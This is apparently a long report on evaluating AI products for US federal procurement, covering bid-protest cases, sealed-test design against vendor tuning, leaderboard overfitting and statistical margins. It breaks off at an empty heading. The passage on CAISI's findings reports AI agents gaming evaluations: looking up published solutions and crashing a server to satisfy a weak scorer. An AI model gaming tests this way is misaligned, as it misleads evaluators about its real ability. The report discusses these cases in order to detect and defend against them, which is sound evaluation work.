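In January 2018, GAO rejected a protest by Leidos over Homeland Security's award of a $95 million contract to Northrop Grumman for the department's database of fingerprints, faces and other biometric data. Vendors can compare their facial recognition results in NIST's public tests, but Defense Daily reports that the most important of the six evaluation factors was an oral presentation, on which the department had rated Northrop Grumman higher. Northrop Grumman also bid the lowest price.

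A company called ARiA protested when the Army didn't select its short paper in a competition for AI that could work at scale. GAO dismissed the protest without judging the technology, because some of the complaints were late objections to the competition's rules and the rest gave no valid basis for a protest.

The closest ruling on a disputed test concerned night sights for .50 calibre rifles. The vendor complained that the agency had tested its samples unreasonably. GAO found that the testers had made reasonable efforts to mount and adjust the sights properly, which was enough even if those efforts hadn't entirely succeeded. By analogy, an agency that followed a vendor's setup instructions for an AI model could probably defend the results even if the vendor later thought of better settings. The analogy is loose, though, because a damaged sight is easier to recognise than a poorly configured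 model.

A dispute can also concern the reliability of an agency's AI-assisted evaluation rather than the accuracy of a product it is buying. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), the contractor Trax sued in July 2026 after losing a protest at GAO. Trax alleges that the Army used an AI tool that invented references to Trax's proposal, and that the records don't show whether a person or the tool identified the winner's strengths. The Army conceded that the record didn't support one of the weaknesses it had found.

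### The duty to consider commercial products

Some vendors complain that an agency never properly tested their product. They usually invoke a 1994 law that tells agencies to buy commercial products, meaning ones already sold on the open market, "to the maximum extent practicable" instead of paying a contractor to develop something new. Agencies must also require their prime (main) contractors to use commercial components where practicable. On defence contracts above $5 million for non-commercial products or services, the agency must take steps to ensure that the prime contractor researches the market first.

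Palantir, a data-analysis company, used this law against the Army. The Army planned to pay for the development of new intelligence software. Before the Army awarded the contract, Palantir protested that the Army had failed to consider products already on sale. The Court of Federal Claims ruled for Palantir in 2016. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, agreed in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018).

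The case established a duty to consider commercial products, but not to buy one or to test it in a particular way. It did lead to testing, however. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Clement, Hume and Kaplan, 2025), another AI company, Percipient.ai, says the Army later field-tested commercial alternatives and eventually bought Palantir's product. Percipient had an interest in presenting the case as a success because it was asking the Supreme Court to let it bring a similar claim.

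### Percipient's untested product

Percipient sells Mirage, a computer-vision product that uses AI to interpret images and video. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the mapping agency that runs Maven, asked for proposals for a system called SAFFIRE. Lyskawa (2025), in *Fed. Circ. Says AI Co. Not 'Interested Party' In Bid Protest*, put the procurement's value at $376.4 million. The agency wanted both computer vision and a large repository for visual intelligence data. Percipient could supply only the computer vision, so it didn't bid, but it hoped the winner would use Mirage as a component.

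CACI won the contract in January 2021. What happened next is in dispute. Fed Circuit Blog, quoting the court's account, describes a demonstration to CACI and a long exchange, after which CACI stopped following up. The mapping agency then borrowed Mirage to evaluate it. Percipient says that the agency tested Mirage only as a machine learning platform and never as the analyst tool the contract called for. It also says that the agency's first evaluations found that Mirage met all of its "analytic transformation requirements".

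CACI (2025) told the Supreme Court that over two years it and the agency had conducted "extensive tests," a phrase it took from a judge who had sided with it. CACI and the agency concluded that Mirage was unsuitable because the government's existing software did more. CACI then updated that software to meet the contract.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a product can meet every requirement and still be worse than the one an agency already has. The test results might have shown whether anyone compared the two products on the analysts' actual work, which is the important question. CACI also had a possible conflict of interest, since it was judging an outside product that would replace some of its own work. According to Mealey's *AI Vendor*, Percipient had questioned whether CACI could evaluate Mirage objectively.

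No court ruled on any of this. Percipient sued in January 2023, and the Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case that May under a law that bars most protests about individual orders placed under an existing contract. A Federal Circuit panel revived the case in June 2024 by two votes to one. The full court then set aside the panel's decision and agreed to consider only whether a company in Percipient's position could sue.

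### The 7–4 decision

The answer depended on one sentence in a 1996 law, which lets "an interested party" object to a solicitation, to an award, or to "any alleged violation of statute or regulation in connection with a procurement". Percipient relied on the last of these, arguing that a company that loses a sale because an agency broke the law is plainly interested in the violation, whether or not it bid on the main contract.

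In August 2025, the court ruled 7–4 against Percipient. Hughes (2025), writing for the majority, held that only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract can sue, whatever the type of challenge. The sentence uses "interested party" only once, so the majority thought the phrase must have the same meaning throughout. Congress had already defined the phrase in a 1984 law on protests, and the majority saw no sign that Congress meant to widen that definition in 1996.

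Judge Stoll dissented. She agreed that the phrase should have a single meaning, but thought it should mean a party whose direct economic interest the challenged action would affect. For a solicitation, that would be a prospective bidder, and for an illegal refusal to consider a commercial component, it could be the company that sells the component. In her view, the majority had put the history of various statutes ahead of the text of the statute it was interpreting.

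The two sides also disagreed about the consequences of a broader right to sue. The Department of Justice warned in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) that it would let potential subcontractors challenge many aspects of how a prime contractor did its work, even when the agency was satisfied. Judge Clevenger, who had dissented from the panel's decision, asked readers to imagine all the products that go into a battleship and how many companies could claim to sell a suitable part.

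Govini, which sells AI software to the Defense Department, supported Percipient. It argued that an agency could now avoid review by placing a purchase inside a larger contract and leaving the choice of product to the prime contractor. The majority had said that companies could still enforce the law through joint bids. Govini disagreed because the law was meant to help the government use existing products, not to make their sellers team up to offer things they had never planned to provide.

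The government and CACI said that Percipient could have joined another bidder's team, or objected before the award that the agency should buy the computer vision separately. CACI added that Percipient hadn't answered any of the agency's early requests for information. Percipient replied, in effect, that it had waited because the agency encouraged it to. It said that a senior analyst had described SAFFIRE as "plug and play" and told the company that the agency might ask to integrate Mirage.

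It is unclear how much enforcement the ruling will prevent. Judge Clevenger saw no evidence that agencies or contractors widely disregard the preference for commercial products, while an April 2025 executive order asserted that agencies had evaded it. Neither statement shows how often a prime contractor rejects a good product without a fair test, and a company that can't sue has little chance of exposing such a case. The agency can still enforce the requirement through its contract, but Percipient complained that the agency had failed to do so.

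Percipient asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The government replied that the order for computer vision would expire on January 30, 2026, after which a new evaluation of Mirage would have no practical effect. The docket for *Percipient.ai, Inc., Petitioner v. United States, et al* (2025) shows that the Court denied the petition on January 12. The denial leaves the Federal Circuit's ruling in force but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it. Washington Technology's *Supreme Court lets stand ruling that blocks subcontractors from protesting* (2026) described the case as a failed attempt to repeat Palantir's strategy. Palantir had objected before the award, as a prospective bidder.

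A vendor can't avoid the ruling by protesting to GAO instead, because the 1984 definition of an interested party also governs GAO protests. Suppose the disability agency hires one contractor to rebuild its entire claims system, and the contractor tests Vendor B's summarising system against its own and picks its own. If Vendor B hadn't bid on the main contract, it couldn't protest that the test was unfair. The agency would have to check the comparison itself, which it could do if the contract required the contractor to test outside products on files the agency chose and to hand over every summary.

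## Which test designs resist tuning by vendors?

Vendors have a reason to prepare for any test an agency announces. A vendor might study the task list, train its model on similar documents, learn from repeated attempts, enter a special version of its product, or have engineers help during the test. Some of this preparation improves the product, but some only raises the test score, so agencies need tests that are hard to tune for or on which tuning barely raises the score.

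### Federal guidelines from 1977 and 1980

Federal buyers faced the same problem in the mainframe era. An agency would give each vendor a set of programs and data that represented its expected workload, then send a team to watch the vendor's machine run them. GAO (1982) found that benchmarking was the most common way for agencies to choose computers. It was the only technique that could reliably compare different machines and was generally acceptable to vendors, but it took a good deal of their time and money.

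Vendors received the benchmark programs in advance to adapt them to their own machines, which also gave them a chance to tune for the test. *Guidelines for Benchmarking ADP Systems in the Competitive Procurement Environment* (1977), from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), advised buyers to change the data at the vendor's site, just before the timed run. (ADP stood for automatic data processing.) The new data was supposed to produce different answers without changing the machine's workload, and buyers were supposed to try it out beforehand.

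The Bureau also wanted buyers to stop vendors from rewriting the test programs to run faster. A vendor had to certify that the software on the test machine was exactly what it had proposed, and the buyer took the list of software from the machine. Buyers usually rejected changes that made the system a nonstandard product, and they could limit how many of the vendor's staff were in the test area. Buyers were to tell vendors in advance how they would judge the results.

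The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline on Constructing Benchmarks for ADP System Acquisitions* (1980) explains that the data was changed to limit what a vendor could gain by tuning its system to the files it had received. The Bureau wanted the solicitation to explain how such changes would be made. It also warned that a vendor could arrange files across its disks so that only the benchmark ran faster. After the award, an agency could sometimes rerun the benchmark to check that the vendor had delivered the system that had been tested.

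The most useful advice in the 1977 guidelines is to design the test so that tuning a product for it also improves its performance on the real workload. If the agency buying medical summaries tests products on realistic files and scores them on errors that could harm claimants, most of what a vendor does to raise its score will also improve its product.

The Bureau also pointed out that vendors raise prices to recover the cost of demonstrations, so a buyer should ask for one only if it plans to use the result.

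### Vendors that know the tasks

Vendors need to know roughly what an agency will test, or they can't offer a suitable product. The agency can still keep the test items in a sealed set that vendors cannot see before or after the test. It might publish the task, such as "list every current diagnosis and the page that supports it", along with a few sample files. A vendor could then practise the task but couldn't store the answers. GAO accepted a similar approach from the Army, which had warned General Dynamics that the data would change. OMB recommends in M-25-22 that vendors have no access to test data.

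The agency's own records are the best source of test items for this purchase. Nobody has published them, and a random sample of recent files will contain about the right mix of faint scans, handwriting and very long histories. But before the agency could use them, privacy officials would have to give approval, someone might have to remove names and other identifying details, and experts would have to write an answer key. At two hours a file, a key for 500 files would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one person's work.

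A sealed test set may be more familiar to some vendors than to others. A company that already processes claims for the agency may have handled the same files, so the agency should choose files that no competing vendor has worked on. Secrecy also hides the agency's mistakes. If the answer key leaves out a diagnosis, a system that correctly finds it will lose credit, and the vendor may never learn why. As a partial remedy, CAISI, NIST's AI centre, suggests that evaluators can share a representative subset of the tasks, which NIST notes would still preserve a held-out test set. Vendors could then point out flaws in the scoring before it affects an award.

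Test files are also hard to keep secret when the vendor runs the model on its own servers, as many AI companies do. The agency has to send the files to those servers and then rely on the vendor's promise not to keep them.

An agency that can't afford many new files can alter the ones it has, as the Bureau recommended in 1977. It might replace a diagnosis, a drug or a date on the day of the test, so that a memorised answer would be wrong. These changes can easily make a file contradict itself. If someone changes "diabetes" to "asthma" on page 12 but leaves the insulin prescription on page 40, a careful system could lose marks for reporting both conditions. An expert would need to check each altered file before the test.

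### Vendors that train on similar data

A vendor can license or create medical records and train its system to summarise them. The agency should welcome this unless the training data includes the test items or close copies of them. The agency can rule that out by using items written after the model's release, because the model can't have trained on text that didn't exist.

Fresh test items resist tuning only if the model stays the same. A vendor may update its product between writing its proposal and taking the test, so the agency should require each vendor to name an exact version by the proposal deadline, then test that version on claims that arrive afterwards. That leaves little time to write an answer key, and the agency needs new items for every competition. Recent claims may also be unusual, perhaps because of a bad flu season or a new form, which makes it harder to compare scores from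 different months.

Fresh test items also fail if the system can look up the answers during the test. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI searched the logs of its earlier tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks. On one set of cybersecurity challenges, two OpenAI models had found published solutions online. CAISI calls this solution contamination and notes that it can happen even when the items are newer than the model.

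Agents also exploited the automatic scoring. In one test, an agent had to attack a server through a particular software flaw, but the scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it failed. On CAISI's internal version of that benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success achieved by cheating. The rates on two other benchmarks were well below 1%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Hamin and Edelman warn that models that are better at solving problems may find new ways to cheat.

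They recommend reading the logs for signs of cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks and giving the model clear rules. For medical summaries, the agency could also turn off internet access, which the job doesn't need. But answers are more likely to leak from the claim files themselves. If the agency tests products on decided claims and leaves its decision letters in the files, a system could copy the list of diagnoses from the letter. It would do much worse on a new claim, which has no letter yet.

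### Vendors that submit repeatedly

Every score an agency reports reveals a little about the sealed answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies how much a participant can learn this way in online machine-learning competitions, where teams submit answers many times and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score.

They describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. The attacker:

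1. submits many lists of random answers
2. keeps the lists that score at least 50%
3. combines them by choosing the most common answer to each question

The vote adds up the small advantages of the random lists that score above 50%. After 1,000 random lists, the combined list would score about 61% on those 4,000 questions. It would score about 50% on any other questions, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject.

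Blum and Hardt tried the attack on the scoring method used by Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions. They used 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public score became strongly biased, while the combined list did no better than chance on the other 8,000. In general, with *k* submissions and *n* questions, the attack can inflate a score in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions would roughly double the inflation.

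Their solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, written η (eta). For each submission, the organiser:

1. calculates the error rate on the sealed items
2. checks whether it is lower than the best reported rate by more than η
3. if so, rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best
4. if not, reports the old best again

With a margin of two percentage points, a vendor's results might look like this:

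| Submission | Actual error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 18% |
| 4 | 16.5% | 18% |

The vendor never learns that its second version did slightly better than its first, so it can't build on a difference that may have been luck.

The proof works by counting what a vendor could learn. Each improved score must beat the last by at least the margin η, and error rates can't fall below zero, so a vendor can receive only about 1/η improved scores, however often it submits. With a two-point margin, that is about 50. A list of which submissions produced an improvement, with their new scores, contains everything the organiser revealed. That list takes at most about (1/η + 2) × log(4*k*/η) bits, which limits how many different systems the feedback could have led the vendor to submit.

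For any one of those systems, the chance that its error rate on *n* sealed items differs from its true rate by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²*n*). Blum and Hardt add up these chances over all the possible systems. The probability that the reported best score is wrong by more than ε + η is then at most:

exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) × log(4*k*/η) + 1)

A small margin reveals more to the vendor, while a large one makes the reported scores coarse. The best compromise is a margin of roughly (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which gives a worst-case error of about the same size. This error grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log(*k*)/*n*).

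The guarantee is too loose for most procurements. With 500 items and ten submissions, the formula gives an error bound of about 26 percentage points, before any constant factor. The Ladder did far better in the experiment with 4,000 answers. Even when Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to work better against it, the bias was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists.

They also offer a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item, and requires an improvement of more than *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of items. Suppose two versions of a summarising system get different results on 50 of 500 files. Then *s* is about 0.32 and the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the new version must get at least eight more files right overall. This is a fairly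 weak test, because a version that was no better could pass by luck around 15% of the time.

When Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed. The competition had little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent, so the result shows only that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

The simplest form of the method assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, for a given accuracy, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has, so a test needs ten times as many items if a participant has ten accounts. Federal buyers could easily face this problem, since several resellers may offer the same developer's model and could pass their scores back to the developer.

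In a single competition, an agency can avoid most of this tuning by giving each vendor one scored attempt and withholding the results until it has made its decision. The Ladder would be more useful for a standing test, such as GSA's tests of models for USAi, if GSA let developers submit repeatedly. Even then, an agency should choose the winner on a separate sealed test set, as Kaggle does for its final ranking. The Ladder deliberately hides small improvements, and a vendor that lost because its improvement was hidden would have a reason to complain.

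### NIST's face recognition evaluations

NIST has for years tested face recognition software on images that developers don't receive. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains that developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers. For a recent video test, described in NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, developers adapted their software to a published interface and encrypted it before submitting it.

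NIST doesn't provide training images, and the software is not allowed to contact a server or adapt to the images it processes. If NIST detects an attempt to contact a server, it stops all of the organisation's tests and deletes the organisation's reports. These rules prevent a developer from collecting the images or having staff answer during the test.

Before the full test, NIST runs the software on a few validation images and checks that the output matches what the developer got on its own machine. This catches installation errors but reveals little about the test images, because the validation images don't necessarily resemble them.

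Many of the test images come from government records. Biometric Update reports that NIST used police booking photos and pictures from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings to study how accuracy varies between demographic groups. NIST ran 189 algorithms on 18.3 million images of 8.5 million people. A buyer of border-control software can learn more from such results than from a test on celebrity photos.

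NIST also limits how often developers can submit software. A developer may submit to the main face tests once every four calendar months, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated April 2025), and this rule was still in place as of March 2026. For its fingerprint test, NIST accepts improved versions once every 90 days. Grother and colleagues write that NIST limits face recognition submissions to slow the rate at which developers can tune to the test data and to save computing time.

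NIST's limit on submissions slows tuning but can't prevent it. The test has no end date, so a developer could make 30 submissions in ten years. NIST also reports error rates for different groups of people and types of image, so a developer learns more than it would from a single score. Buyers want that detail too, so NIST can't easily withhold it.

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) bars anonymous participation, and NIST publishes results under the developer's name. A developer therefore can't privately test many variants and publish only the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. NIST's main results page lists only each developer's two most recent algorithms, but NIST keeps older reports in an archive.

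A drawback of running one central test is that every developer has to wait when it stops. NIST paused its face and iris tests in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. By March 2026 it was publishing updates again, including first results for two companies, as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported.

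The main weakness for a buyer is that NIST tests what the developer submits, which may differ from what the developer sells. The validation step compares two copies of the submission and doesn't check either against the commercial product. The method is also hard to apply to large language models, because companies that sell access to a hosted model rarely hand over its weights, and OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding them.

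### Special versions and outside help

A vendor could submit a version it doesn't sell, or run the standard version with more computing effort than its price covers. The agency should record the version, the effort setting, the model's standing instructions and any tools it can use. If the vendor supplies the software itself, the agency can also calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This takes almost no effort and lets the agency check later whether the vendor delivered the same software. With a hosted model, the agency sees only a version name, and the vendor controls what runs under that name.

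An agency has much more control over a test when it runs the product on its own hardware. It can disconnect the system from the internet, keep the test files to itself and prevent anyone from helping the system during the test. But the agency needs expensive chips and engineers who can set up each product properly. The method suits models with downloadable weights and would exclude vendors that offer only hosted models. A vendor could still supply a version made specially for the test. A product may also run badly on unfamiliar equipment, though a check like NIST's validation step would catch some of those failures before they affected a score.

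For a hosted model, the agency can run the test from an ordinary customer account without telling the vendor exactly when, which makes it harder for the vendor to give the test special treatment. A short deadline also limits how much the vendor's staff can help. If the agency sends 500 files of 300 pages each and wants all the summaries within a few hours, the staff can't read 150,000 pages in time. Neither method prevents a model from behaving differently if it detects that it is being tested.

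Live demonstrations need rules about who does what. The Army, for example, let only one person from each vendor operate that vendor's system. For medical summaries, agency staff could operate every product, since claims staff will have to do so later. An operator's mistake could make a good product do badly, but a practice session on the sample files would reduce that risk. A vendor's engineer could be available to fix a broken connection while someone records every change.

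The best protection against a vendor entering a special version for the test is to repeat the sealed test after the award, using the system that staff receive. A vendor that expects this has less to gain from entering something it can't deliver. The repeat takes little extra work because the agency already has the files and the answer key. But switching vendors is harder by then, so the contract needs to state what happens if the score falls by more than the normal variation between runs.

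A good score on the repeat test could come from tuning, because a vendor that hosts its own system received the files during the competition. The agency can check by adding new files of the same kind. If the system does well on the old files but clearly worse on the new ones, the vendor may have trained on the old set, though the agency would first have to rule out that the new files are harder.

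### NIST's new guidance and AI testbed

NIST is now building a broader version of its face recognition tests. In July, NIST (2026) published a plan for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that developers can't see. Organisations can contribute either a model or a private dataset with a task. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes each model's scores by name, with measures of uncertainty.

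The disability agency could in principle offer a set of medical files and have several models tested on them without building its own system. NIST's plan includes enough security for sensitive but unclassified government data. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect all submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for such material.

AITE is too new for most buyers to rely on. It started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the tests cover controlling quantum devices, checking variations in human genomes and recognising public safety events in images, each with 641 to 10,000 trials. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks but has given no dates for the later phases. NIST warns that buyers shouldn't expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a vendor competing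 for a contract might not take part unless the solicitation required it.

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide for organisations that run their own tests. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models, but also hopes it will inform procurement decisions. The draft covers how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results. It concerns tests that a computer runs and scores automatically, so it would cover only part of a medical summary test if experts had to judge the summaries.

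Two other NIST publications fill some of the gaps. AI 800-3, a February 2026 report on the statistics of benchmark scores, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on similar, unseen questions. Buyers need the second figure. In August, NIST published a draft of its TEVV-Athlon framework, a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own needs.

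International guidance is narrower. In July, NAAIMES (2026) published advice for outside evaluators that builds on the AI 800-2 draft but does not cover how to create a new test or interpret the results. An agency with an unusual task, such as summarising disability files, still has to design much of the test itself.

### A design for the medical summaries

The agency could start by drawing about 1,000 recently decided claims at random, leaving out any that a likely bidder has handled. Staff would remove the decision letters and write the answer keys, which would take one person about a year at two hours a file. They would then split the files at random into two sealed sets of 500, so that neither is likely to be much harder than the other. They would also prepare about 20 sample files, with answers, to publish with the solicitation.

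Because nobody has published these files, they don't have to be newer than the models, so the agency can prepare them before it issues the solicitation. It should still require each vendor to name, by the proposal deadline, the version it will sell, and it should test that version.

The agency would be wise to disclose more than the evaluation factors that the law requires, because a vendor that knew about a condition and didn't object in time will find it hard to protest later. The agency could divide the information as follows:

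| | What the solicitation discloses | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | What each summary must contain, the kinds of file in the test and their rough proportions | The test files |
| **Scoring** | How evaluators count missed and invented diagnoses, and how much each matters | The answer keys |
| **Changes to the data** | That the test files differ from the samples, and that staff may alter details | The alterations |
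| **Conditions** | The number of attempts, time allowed, internet access, role of vendor staff and procedure if a connection fails | The exact time of the test |
| **Version** | That the vendor must test the version and settings it is offering at the proposed price | Nothing |
| **After the award** | That the agency will repeat the test, the score required and the consequences of missing it | The new files |

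The rough proportions matter. If a tenth of the files are mostly handwritten and the solicitation doesn't mention handwriting, a vendor could argue that the agency used an unstated evaluation criterion. Telling vendors about the handwriting encourages them to improve at something the agency needs, without revealing anything about a particular file.

Before the test, vendors with hosted models would sign an agreement not to keep the files, train on them or let staff read them. NIST uses participation agreements in its own tests, and in its *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation Participation Agreement* (2024) it promises in return to protect the developer's software as confidential business information. The disability agency could make vendors a similar promise. The agency would have trouble proving that a vendor had broken the agreement, which is another reason to include new files in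 the later test.

Each vendor would first connect to the agency's test system and process the sample files in an unscored trial run. Agency staff would then send the first sealed set through an ordinary customer account and save every summary, along with the version and settings. They would tell vendors nothing about the results until the agency had chosen a winner or started negotiations.

The agency would need a second sealed set if it negotiated, because vendors would hear about their significant weaknesses and could improve their products before submitting revised proposals. If the agency retested the products on the same 500 files, it couldn't tell whether a vendor had fixed a general problem or only the errors it had heard about. Without negotiations, the agency could save the second set for a new evaluation after a protest.

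Debriefings can also leak test items. A losing vendor will want to know which diagnoses its system missed, and the agency has to explain the significant weaknesses it found. The agency could report that the system often missed conditions mentioned only in handwritten notes, and give the number of such errors, without handing over the files. If the vendor protested, the agency might have to show the files to the vendor's lawyers under a protective order that bars them from sharing the files with their client.

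After the award, the agency would rerun the first set on the system that staff will use and add perhaps 100 files from claims that had arrived since the competition. Suppose the winner had found 92% of diagnoses in the competition, and the contract required at least 90%. A score of 84% on both groups of files would suggest that the vendor had delivered a weaker system. A score of 92% on the old files and 84% on the new ones would suggest that the vendor had tuned the system to the old files or that the new files were harder, so experts would need to compare the two groups before the agency acted.

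## How large must a test be, and who should score it?

Suppose the agency buying medical summaries tests two vendors on 200 sealed files. Graders count a summary as right if it includes every current diagnosis and invents none. Vendor A charges $4 million and gets 82% of its summaries right, while Vendor B charges $6 million and gets 86% right. B gets eight more summaries right, and the source selection authority has to decide whether that lead is worth an extra $2 million.

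### The margin around a score

The 200 files are a sample of the work the system will do, and another 200 would give slightly different scores. For a score *p* on *n* files, the standard error is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which is 2.5 percentage points for B and 2.7 for A. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, and intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The interval runs from 81% to 91% for B and from 77% to 87% for A.

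The agency cares more about the gap between them. If each vendor had summarised a separate sample of 200 files, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(2.5² + 2.7²) = 3.7 points

The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 7 points either way. The results are therefore compatible with anything from A being 3 points better to B being 11 points better.

B summarized more of these 200 claims correctly, but the buyer can't be sure it will do the same with the claims that arrive next year. NIST counts poor measurement of uncertainty among the shortcomings of common benchmark practice, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

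### How many files to use

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. If B really is 4 points better, a test with separate samples of 200 would detect it only about one time in five. Researchers often aim for 80% power. The number of files each vendor would need is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *d*²

Here 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, 0.84 sets the power at 80%, and *d* is the gap. For scores of 86% and 82%, the test needs about 1,300 files per vendor. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this kind of calculation. Its developers were responding to a 2020 finding that standard language test sets are too small for many of the differences that papers report as significant.

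The agency needs far fewer files if both vendors summarise the same ones. Some files are hard for every product, and a paired comparison removes much of that shared variation by comparing the vendors' scores on each file. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting these paired differences and their standard errors whenever testers compare models.

Suppose both vendors are right on 79% of the files and both wrong on 11%. Only B is right on 7%, and only A on 3%. The agency gives each file a difference of 1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out Miller's formula for the standard error of the average difference:

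√(Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² ÷ (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*)

In this formula, *d*ᵢ is the difference on one file and *d̄* is the average. For right-or-wrong scores, it is almost exactly √((*q* − *d*²) ÷ *n*), where *q* is the share of files on which exactly one vendor is right. With *q* at 10%, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. The same substitution in the power formula gives:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.04²) ÷ 0.04² = about 480 files

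| | Margin on the gap with 200 files | Files needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate files** | 7 points | 1,300 per vendor |
| **Same files, exactly one vendor right on 20%** | 6 points | 970 |
| **Same files, exactly one vendor right on 10%** | 4 points | 480 |

A sealed set of 500 files would therefore be about large enough. The agency won't know *q* in advance, but it could estimate it roughly by running two commercially available models on old files before issuing the solicitation. It should also decide how large a gap matters, because detecting a 2-point gap takes roughly four times as many files as detecting a 4-point gap.

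Comparing more vendors raises the chance of a lucky result. If three products are equally good and the agency compares every pair, there is about a 12% chance that at least one pair will appear to differ. The evalci library can correct for this with Holm's method, which uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the products were equally good. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last below 0.05. The agency stops at the first p-value that doesn't meet its threshold.

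### Repeated runs and related items

Because a generative model's summaries of one file can differ, running each file several times averages out some of the variation. With *k* runs of each file, the standard error of the score becomes:

√((variance between files + variance between runs ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose Vendor B's system always gets 76% of the files right, always gets 4% wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the remaining 20% right. A single run on 200 files gives a score with a margin of error of plus or minus 4.8 percentage points. Five runs on the same files reduce the margin to 3.9 points, and even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 3.7. A single run on 1,000 different files would reduce it to 2.2.

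New files are therefore more informative, but extra runs need no new answer keys. Extra runs also show that a fifth of claimants would get a correct summary only by luck, which the average score doesn't show. The agency should fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them, or it could report the best of many attempts, as some vendors do. Miller advises against changing a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make scores steadier. A buyer should also avoid doing so because it should test the settings that staff will use.

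An agency that ran a test of 200 files five times and treated the results as 1,000 independent ones would report a margin of error of 2.2 points when the real one was 3.9. Mistakes in reported margins seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a vendor reports a margin of 3 points and its standard error is too small by that much, the true margin is between 5 and 7.5 points.

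The same problem arises when one file supplies several test items. If the agency scores ten diagnoses in each of 500 files, it has 5,000 results, but one illegible scan could cause several misses at once. Statisticians call such groups of related items clusters. Miller's clustered formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

√(SE² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

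Here *n* is the number of items, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two items from the same file, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If the system tends to miss diagnoses in the same file together, the sum is positive and the margin grows. If accuracy is 90% and results in the same file have a correlation of 0.2, the margin rises from 0.8 points to 1.4. The 5,000 diagnoses then provide about as much information as 1,800 unrelated ones.

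An agency can also find the margin by resampling. It draws 500 files at random from the 500 it tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval. Each time it draws a file, it must include every result from that file.

NIST recommends a more elaborate approach, described in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It uses mixed models, which can separate the sources of variation in the scores by estimating how good each AI system is and how hard each test item is at the same time. The models can also help an agency find bad items, since an item that every system fails may have a mistake in its answer key.

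For a single purchase, the simpler formulas are probably enough, and officials will find them easier to explain in a bid protest. They can also be more robust. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* notes that a basic mixed model uses one pooled figure for how closely items in a cluster are related. Miller's formula works directly from the data, so it is more reliable when some files contain many near-duplicate items and others don't.

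### Choosing when the gap is within the margin

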